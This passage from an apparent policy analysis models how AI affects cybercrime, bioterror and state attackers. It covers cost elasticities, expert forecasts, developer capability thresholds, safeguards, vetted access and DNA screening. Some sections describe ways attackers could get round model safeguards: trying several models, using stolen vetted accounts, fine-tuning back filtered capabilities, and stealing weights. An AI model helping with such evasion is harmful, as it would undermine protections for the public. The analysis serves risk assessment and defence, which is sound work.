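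The survey's first wave, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and eight experts. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at about 12 per cent, rising to 41 per cent in the AI scenario. The median superforecaster's estimate rose from 5 to 15 per cent. Estimates of total yearly damage from worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion among experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

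Halstead and Righetti consider the totals without AI implausible because major worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. The relative increase may be more useful. A two- to fivefold rise from $1 billion would add $1 billion to $4 billion a year, within the model's range.

The survey is still weak evidence. The authors recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report. Only four experts answered the second wave, which produced the willingness figures in the table. The model also assumes that AI does not help defenders. The authors expect the danger to be greatest in the first weeks and months after a capable AI model's release, before most users have installed fixes for the flaws it finds.

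The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. They answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

### States that steal and states that spy

North Korea steals because international sanctions make it hard to earn foreign currency. It took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025. The second theft was worth about 6,000 times what WannaCry collected. North Korea has not released another worm on WannaCry's scale. A profit-driven attacker would behave the same way after finding a better method, but North Korea may also have lacked another suitable exploit.

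A state team, unlike a criminal gang, has little reason to fear arrest. In the earlier example, an extortion crew had a full cost of $10,000, of which $4,000 covered laundering and the risk of prison. If the risk of prison made up half of that $4,000, a state team without it would have a full cost of $8,000. If AI cut the $6,000 of other work by 90 per cent, the state team's full cost would fall to $2,600 and the crew's to $4,600. Assuming an exponent of 1, the state team would then have 3.1 times as many worthwhile targets as before, and the crew 2.2 times as many.

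North Korea's largest gains come from a few enormous thefts, so it may have little interest in pursuing many small targets. Laundering is also a serious obstacle, and it is unclear how much of the $1.5 billion North Korea will be able to use. Few other governments need to steal, because they can raise taxes. AI is therefore more likely to help each North Korean team attempt more thefts, and succeed more often, than to increase the number of states that steal.

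Cost matters less to spies. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, a leading state's best hackers steal missile and aircraft designs from a weapons manufacturer. Murray and colleagues found that October 2025 AI reduced the number of attacks in this scenario, though the simulated experts' narrow ranges may explain the fall. Almost no change would be more plausible, because a state that badly wants the designs and already employs the hackers is probably trying to steal them anyway. AI could still affect whether the state succeeds.

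States may also deliberately limit the damage they do. In SaferAI's two sabotage scenarios, the attackers prepare to cut off electricity during a future crisis, but want to avoid damage severe enough to provoke full-scale retaliation. The number of attacks then depends mainly on international politics, and the attackers may have no use for an AI system that could make the blackout worse.

### Profit-driven crime that kills

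Ransomware gangs can kill people by disabling hospitals. The best estimate, made in 2023 by the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, is that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare is the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients normally die during a hospital stay, but during an attack this rose to about 4 in 100.

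That comes to 7 to 11 deaths a year in one country, counting only Medicare patients. Terrorists' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks have killed about 16 people a year worldwide. The figures are surprisingly close, given that the gangs were not trying to kill anyone.

Individual deaths are much harder to attribute to a cyberattack. After a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death. WannaCry disrupted many English hospitals, but a 2019 study found no increase in reported deaths. The researchers warned that deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients.

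Ransomware attacks on hospitals should increase as costs fall, like any other ransomware. But a modeller has to count the damage from each successful attack in lives as well as dollars. If cheaper attacks doubled the number of hospitals hit and nothing else changed, deaths would double too.

Ransomware gangs have mixed incentives when choosing targets. A hospital has a strong reason to pay quickly, but endangering patients provokes governments to act against the gang. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, yet it made an arrest over the Colonial Pipeline attack after the incident damaged relations with the United States. The ransomware group BlackMatter avoided certain sectors for fear of a similar reaction. If AI lets more inexperienced criminals enter the business, some may be less careful about whom they attack.

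Other profit-driven criminals kill on purpose. Kempkey and colleagues report that drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. This rise shows that violent attacks can multiply quickly when a cheap weapon is useful to a criminal business, though AI isn't known to have caused it. Cartels use violence against rivals and the authorities to protect their income, so they have little reason to want an epidemic.

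### Money in biological and chemical crime

Extortionists have also used poison. In 1984 a group in Japan left poisoned sweets, labelled as such, in shops to force confectionery companies to pay. In 2017 a man in Germany put poisoned baby food on supermarket shelves and demanded nearly €12 million. Nobody died in either case. An extortionist needs to frighten a company, and deaths would bring more police without necessarily bringing more money.

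A convincing false threat may work as well as a real one. AI could therefore increase threats without increasing poisonings. Most of the added harm would then be the cost of clearing shelves and investigating.

In 2014 American agents arrested a man in Florida who had sold a toxin on a dark-web market. Cheaper production might attract more sellers like him, but they would still need customers, so poisonings would increase only if price or scarcity had been holding buyers back. Many of those buyers have a single victim in mind, and START's criminal cases average about one death each. The greater danger is that a seller who cares only about money might supply the rare customer who wants to kill thousands.

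A mass-casualty attacker could also hire a specialist who doesn't share the attacker's aim. The best-known trade of this sort was run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, whose network supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. No comparable network is publicly known for biological weapons.

Suppose a specialist would normally charge $100,000 for the work, but faces a 10 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $5 million. The specialist would then accept no less than $600,000. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, the fee falls only to $510,000, because $500,000 of it compensates for the legal risk. AI would make a much larger difference if it replaced the specialist entirely, because the attacker would save the whole fee and avoid involving someone who might back out or go to the police. In the risk formula, replacing the specialist would increase the number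 of people able to attack.

### Whether motive is the right dividing line

These cases support an objection to sorting attackers by motive at all. North Korea mixes crime with state policy, and NotPetya was sabotage disguised as extortion. The motives behind about 30 per cent of the major worms are unknown. An attacker's skill, money or group size is easier to judge than motive, and may better predict what the attacker will do. Aum Shinrikyo's size, for example, helped it outlast most lone plotters.

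Zhang's 2026 taxonomy takes this approach and covers only capacity. It bases its levels, where possible, on criteria an outsider can check. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Defining attackers by capacity suits capability tests well because a developer can recruit volunteers with a biology degree and give them three months and a fixed budget, but cannot recruit people who want to start an epidemic.

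If each potential attacker decides independently, the GovAI estimates imply that one of the most capable states is over 1,000 times as likely as a single hobbyist to be willing to release a worm. About 1 in 220,000 hobbyists would be willing in a given year, compared with 1 in 160 of the states. The chance that somebody in the class would release one is still higher for hobbyists, at 90 per cent or more against 3 to 35 per cent for the states, because there are about a million hobbyists and only five such states. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that their model might have been better with a separate factor for the number of attackers.

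A scale of capacity leaves out motive, as the estimates for teams of ten show. The authors put the chance that one of these teams would release a worm at 4 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 90 per cent. This class includes extortion gangs, industrial spies and terrorist organisations. The authors' low figure rests largely on the gangs' reasons for avoiding worms, which wouldn't deter a terrorist group that wanted widespread destruction. Some respondents may have had a different kind of team in mind.

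Motive also determines how the number of attempted attacks changes when attacks take less work. An extortion gang and a terrorist group might have the same skills, staff and budget. If AI halves the work needed to break into a company, the gang can attack twice as many companies, and will probably attack more than before if victims keep paying. The terrorists, who were planning to sabotage one power station, may still attempt only that one, with a better chance of success.

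Knowing whether attackers want money is not enough to predict how they will respond when attacks become easier or harder. The hobbyists who wrote worms earned nothing from most of them, and their attacks declined when the work became harder. To predict what happens when it becomes easier again, a modeller also needs to know how many people want to attack but have been unable to.

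## What attacker motives imply for tests, thresholds and safeguards

AI acts on different parts of the risk formula in cybercrime and in biological attacks, so developers need different tests and safeguards for each. These are reasonable starting assumptions for three kinds of attack:

| | Profit-driven cybercrime | Lone attackers trying to start an epidemic | Chemical terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
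| Number of attackers | 117 active ransomware groups and many more fraudsters; AI probably adds newcomers | About 2.6 people a year on Righetti's central estimates, with a very wide range; AI may tempt more to try | Few; wars may matter more than technology |
| Attempts per attacker | Often hundreds a year; AI adds more until negotiation or laundering takes up all the time | Usually one | Usually one or a few |
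| Chance of success | A few per cent; AI raises it in most scenarios | Far below 1 per cent; AI could multiply it several times | Higher than for biology; AI probably adds less |
| Damage per success | About $800,000 in SaferAI's small-firm scenario; AI brings both larger thefts and smaller victims within reach | About 2.5 million deaths, with or without AI | Two to three deaths on average, though a group like Aum can do far more harm |
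| Evidence | Monthly victim counts, but little data on costs | One large laboratory trial and expert judgement | Decades of incident records, but hardly any trials |

A modeller of cybercrime should let the number of attempts respond to the cost of an attack. Nobody has measured how strongly it responds (the elasticity), so it makes sense to show the results for several values. If AI cuts the full cost of an attack by 30 per cent, attempts rise by about 20 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 70 per cent at 1.5.

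For epidemics, most of the change in risk should come from the chance that an attempt succeeds. On Righetti's central estimates, about 1 in 1,500 serious attempts would cause an epidemic today, and about 1 in 380 would once AI passes his two tests. Modellers should still vary the number of people who try. If AI made people without a biology PhD five times as willing to try, instead of twice, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 3.1 per cent instead of 1.4.

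### What to test for cybercrime

Developers often judge a model by the hardest hacking task it can complete. This measure suits worms and state operations, which depend on rare skills, but extortion crews and fraudsters mostly need ordinary tasks done cheaply. Suppose one model breaks into a well-defended network once in 100 tries, at $50 a try, so each success costs $5,000. A second model can't do this, but it breaks into poorly defended small firms in 8 tries out of 10, at $2 a try, or $2.50 per success. The second model would probably lead to more crime, even though it would look safer on a test of the hardest task each can complete.

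Testers also have to decide how many tries to allow. Zhang asks whether 5 or 100 tries would better reflect the time and money an attacker has. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success per try has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 5 tries, and about an 87 per cent chance in 100. A criminal with thousands of possible victims can tolerate 100 failures. Someone trying to break into one particular company may have only a few tries before its security staff notice. Testers should therefore report the success rate per try and how often a failed try would have raised an alarm.

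Tests of throughput, the number of attacks one person can run in a week, should cover the work that follows a break-in, because negotiation can limit a crew's income. They could include sorting stolen files and talking to simulated fraud victims, which ordinary hacking tests leave out.

Among the policies Zhang collected, Meta's comes closest to measuring cost. It refers to greatly reducing the money or time needed for work that would take a team of experts at least a month. A developer could enter such a saving in the break-even model. If a model halved the $6,000 cost of the automatable work in the earlier ransomware example, the full cost would fall from $10,000 to $7,000. With an exponent of 1, the crew would have about 1.4 times as many worthwhile targets.

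### What to test for biology

The most useful number for biology is the share of people with a given level of training who succeed within the time a plotter is likely to last. Suppose one model enables 10 per cent of science graduates to complete a laboratory task in three months, and another enables 20 per cent to complete it in a year. If people succeed only at the end of each period, Righetti's perseverance rates (32 per cent at three months and 8 per cent at a year) mean that 3.2 per cent of plotters would succeed with the faster model and 1.6 per cent with the slower one. By this measure, the faster model is twice as dangerous, even though only half as many volunteers would succeed with it in a trial.

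Researchers should therefore record when each participant succeeds. They can then correct for the fact that volunteers drop out less often than plotters.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting results separately for each group of users, and measuring separately how well they find information, plan, troubleshoot, do the physical work and recover from failure. Biology PhDs and science graduates need separate results because Righetti considers the PhDs ten times as likely to attempt an attack. Recovery from failure deserves particular attention because a plotter may be most likely to give up after a setback.

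Trials also need to be larger. By the standard calculation, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent. Such a trial would be nearly twice the size of the 2025 trial and, at the same spending per person, would cost about $3.4 million.

### Which attackers the current frameworks name

The main developer frameworks that set capability thresholds are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

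Developers of general-purpose AI can follow a European Union code of practice to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes a draft under which developers were to state when they would stop because they couldn't keep risk below an unacceptable level. Under the final code, published in July 2025, developers should estimate the probability and severity of harm.

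| | Biological and chemical attackers | Cyber attackers | Assumption about attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams for novel weapons | No cyber threshold | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with basic relevant training; experts for novel weapons | None at the High level; "unilateral actors" at the Critical level | Terrorist attacks become more frequent and cyberattacks more numerous, but no figures |
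| Google, April 2026 | People or groups with low to medium resources | None in the threshold | No figure, but evidence about attempted misuse can affect safeguards |
| EU code, July 2025 | "Malicious actors" | "Malicious actors" | Left to the developer's own estimate |

None of the thresholds includes an attempt rate. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy warned that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass casualties, but it didn't estimate how many of them would try. The EU code comes closest, because it calls for estimating the probability of misuse, which requires an assumption about how many people will attempt it.

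OpenAI's thresholds fit the difference between the two kinds of attacker best. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, and in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. But the biology threshold doesn't specify how many novices have to benefit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could mean 0.01 per cent of them or all of them. Among the world's 20 million or so relevant science graduates, that could be anywhere from 2,000 people to all 20 million. Righetti's threshold of an extra 10 per cent of graduates is much easier to test.

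OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities depends on how difficult the attacks are that a model can carry out. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for its Astra model, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. That conclusion is important evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with Astra, but it doesn't show how much ordinary crime would increase. OpenAI may change these thresholds, since in August it was rewriting the framework that sets them (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety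 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The frameworks also focus on catastrophes. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he considers enough to qualify. A 40 per cent rise in cybercrime would cost about $200 billion a year, but spread over a huge number of small incidents. OpenAI tracks risks whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy, so it is unclear whether a gradual rise in fraud would count. For profit-driven crime, it would make more sense to base a threshold on total yearly losses than on the worst single attack.

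Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but warn that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may give a broad range instead of a clear line. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI, for example, runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Developers could use a risk model to choose a capability threshold, publish the attempt rate they assumed, and then test only for the capability. An outsider who disagreed with that rate could work out where the threshold should have been.

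This assumption would fit into some existing guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to specify the attacker and the estimated impact in their cyber scenarios. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses each risk by the source of the threat, the setting in which people use the model and the capability that enables harm. A developer using either approach could also specify the attacker's motive, expected number of attempts and likely response if attacks became cheaper.

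### How safeguards affect each kind of attacker

Safeguards on an AI model make crime more expensive. Suppose they add $1,000 to the $10,000 cost of an attack. At an elasticity of 1.5, attacks fall by about 13 per cent, and the criminals who stop are those who barely made a profit. But safeguards can't raise the cost of an attack by more than the extra cost of getting the same help elsewhere. If another model provides it for an extra $200, criminals will switch, and attacks will fall by only about 3 per cent.

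A determined mass-casualty attacker may try every available model. Suppose five models could help, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a particular attacker. If the safeguards fail independently, 41 per cent of attackers who try all five will get help from at least one. Raising each model's chance of refusing to 99 per cent cuts this to 5 per cent. But if one of the five has no safeguards, every attacker who tries all five will get help, no matter how often the other four refuse.

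Partial safeguards can still help, because some plotters will give up after a refusal and others will attract attention. If each of five developers has a 20 per cent chance of noticing an attempt and reporting it to the police, about two-thirds of people who try all five developers' models will be reported.

#### Vetted access

Anthropic now offers one model with two levels of protection. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. OpenAI's framework includes a similar approach, "trust-based access", which relies on choosing users who won't cause severe harm. In its early plans for vetting, Anthropic (2026) proposed judging applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their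 work.

Vetting means criminals can no longer simply open an account under a false name. They can still use access stolen from a legitimate customer, as ShinyHunters affiliates did for about three weeks. Protection therefore depends on how well each approved organisation guards its accounts and how quickly Anthropic notices unusual activity.

In biology, insiders are the main concern because the approved users are the people with the most relevant training. But the absolute risk is small. If 10,000 biology PhDs had access and each had a 0.3 in a million chance of starting an attempt each year, we would expect one attempt about every 330 years. Righetti's tenfold uncertainty in either direction gives a range of roughly 33 to 3,300 years. Vetting may lower the rate further, and monitoring gives Anthropic some chance of catching an insider.

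#### Removing dangerous material from training

The Chinese developer Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

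The reduction is larger for attacks that need several steps. A model that completes each step 90.5 per cent of the time completes five in a row 61 per cent of the time. At 81 per cent per step, the figure is 35 per cent. But if the attacker can retry each failed step once, with the same independent chance of success, the figures rise to 96 and 83 per cent. Criminals can often retry, so removing the material probably raises their costs only a little. Removal may matter more for attacks in which a single mistake alerts the victim.

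Users can also train an open-weight model further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a case in which developers filtered a biological model's training data to try to keep out a capability, and researchers recovered part of it. A typical novice plotter probably couldn't do this, but only one skilled person has to do it and publish the result.

#### Open-weight models

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't monitor users, withdraw the model or repair its safeguards. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones, and notes that leading open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have published little about the attackers they have in mind. If open-weight models without effective safeguards keep catching up, safeguards on closed models mainly delay attackers' access to dangerous capabilities.

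Delaying AI help to attackers is useful against cybercrime if defenders spend the time finding and fixing flaws. Delay has some value in biology too. Righetti estimates that AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A six-month delay would therefore reduce the chance of an epidemic by about 1 in 220. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that would save about 11,000 lives on average.

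A thief could also make a closed model public. Google recommends the same level of security against theft for its cyber and biology thresholds. It reasons that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to have the skills to steal a model. But a criminal gang could steal one and sell it to them.

All three developers can consider how much risk their model adds to what other models already pose. If an equally capable model is available without safeguards, another one adds little to the chance that a plotter finds help. It may still help criminals, who care about price and convenience. But every developer could use this argument to justify weak safeguards. OpenAI says it would lower its safeguards on these grounds only if overall risk didn't rise meaningfully, it announced the change, and it stayed more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires approval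 from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust for any risk report that relies heavily on this argument.

### Payment bans, arrests and DNA-order screening

A ban on ransom payments would make attacks less likely to make money. If it halved the chance of payment, the crew in the earlier example would need a ransom of $400,000 instead of $200,000 and, with an exponent of 1, would have half as many worthwhile targets. Attacks may fall by less than that, since criminals have claimed more victims in recent years even as fewer victims paid. Some victims would pay secretly, and criminals could turn to fraud or sell the stolen data. A ban would not affect people who attack for an ideology.

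Arrests deter profit-driven criminals by making crime riskier, but when some go to prison, others can target the same victims. Mass-casualty attackers are much less likely to be replaced. When there are only two or three serious attempts a year, stopping one removes a large share of the danger.

AI may make these arrests harder by shortening plots. If the police had a 5 per cent chance of discovering a plot each month, they would discover 46 per cent of plots that took a year but only 14 per cent of those that took three months. Righetti's scenario leaves the chance of avoiding the police unchanged, so it may underestimate the risk from shorter plots.

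Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and their orders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical object. Screening works whichever AI model a plotter used, including an open-weight one, but it does not prevent cybercrime or attacks with chemical weapons. If it stopped 80 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would fall from 1.05 to 0.21 per cent, close to the 0.15 per cent Righetti estimates without AI. Stopping that many would require consistent screening across the industry. Righetti also lists such checks among the defences AI might help people get past, so they will need to improve along with the models.

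In its framework, Google expects automated defences and changes in behaviour to limit the harm from cyberattacks, but considers defences against some biological and chemical threats much harder to build. A company can install a software fix within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. This is a reason to accept more risk of misuse in cybersecurity, where the same model can also help defenders find flaws.

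### Learning from incidents

Extortion groups named about 940 victims a month in the third quarter of 2026. If attacks were independent, the monthly count would typically vary by about 30 by chance, so a rise of 20 per cent would stand out within a month. But attacks come in bursts, so the count varies more than that, and it doesn't show whether AI caused a rise. Even so, a developer can release a model to a few customers, watch for misuse and tighten its safeguards before releasing it more widely.

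*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, at least with models that developers can withdraw. This is plausible for cybercrime, where criminals attack many victims and developers can investigate the early cases. It is less convincing for biology, because the first successful attack could cause an epidemic. Failed plots might give some warning, but many never become public.

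A quiet period is also very weak evidence about biological risk. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 98.5 per cent if the yearly chance of one is 0.15 per cent, and still 90 per cent if the yearly chance is 1.05 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after ten quiet years, give the lower one a probability of only 52 per cent. It would take about 330 quiet years to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher rate by 7 to 1 in the year it happened, provided investigators could tell that it was deliberate.

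Counting plots would be faster than waiting for epidemics, but even a decade of police records could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Righetti's central estimates imply about 26 serious attempts in ten years without AI and about 52 with it. If the authorities discovered one in ten, they would expect to find 2.6 cases without AI's effect and 5.2 with it. There would be a 12 per cent chance of finding five or more at the lower rate, and a 41 per cent chance of finding four or fewer at the higher rate.

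Google's framework allows weaker safeguards if past data suggest that few people attempt a particular kind of misuse. That is reasonable for cybercrime, where a mistake would soon show up in the figures. For biological attacks, few known attempts might mean that few people are trying, that existing safeguards are working or that nobody has noticed the plots. Developers can learn more from a few months of repeated laboratory trials and attempts to defeat their own safeguards than from years without an attack.
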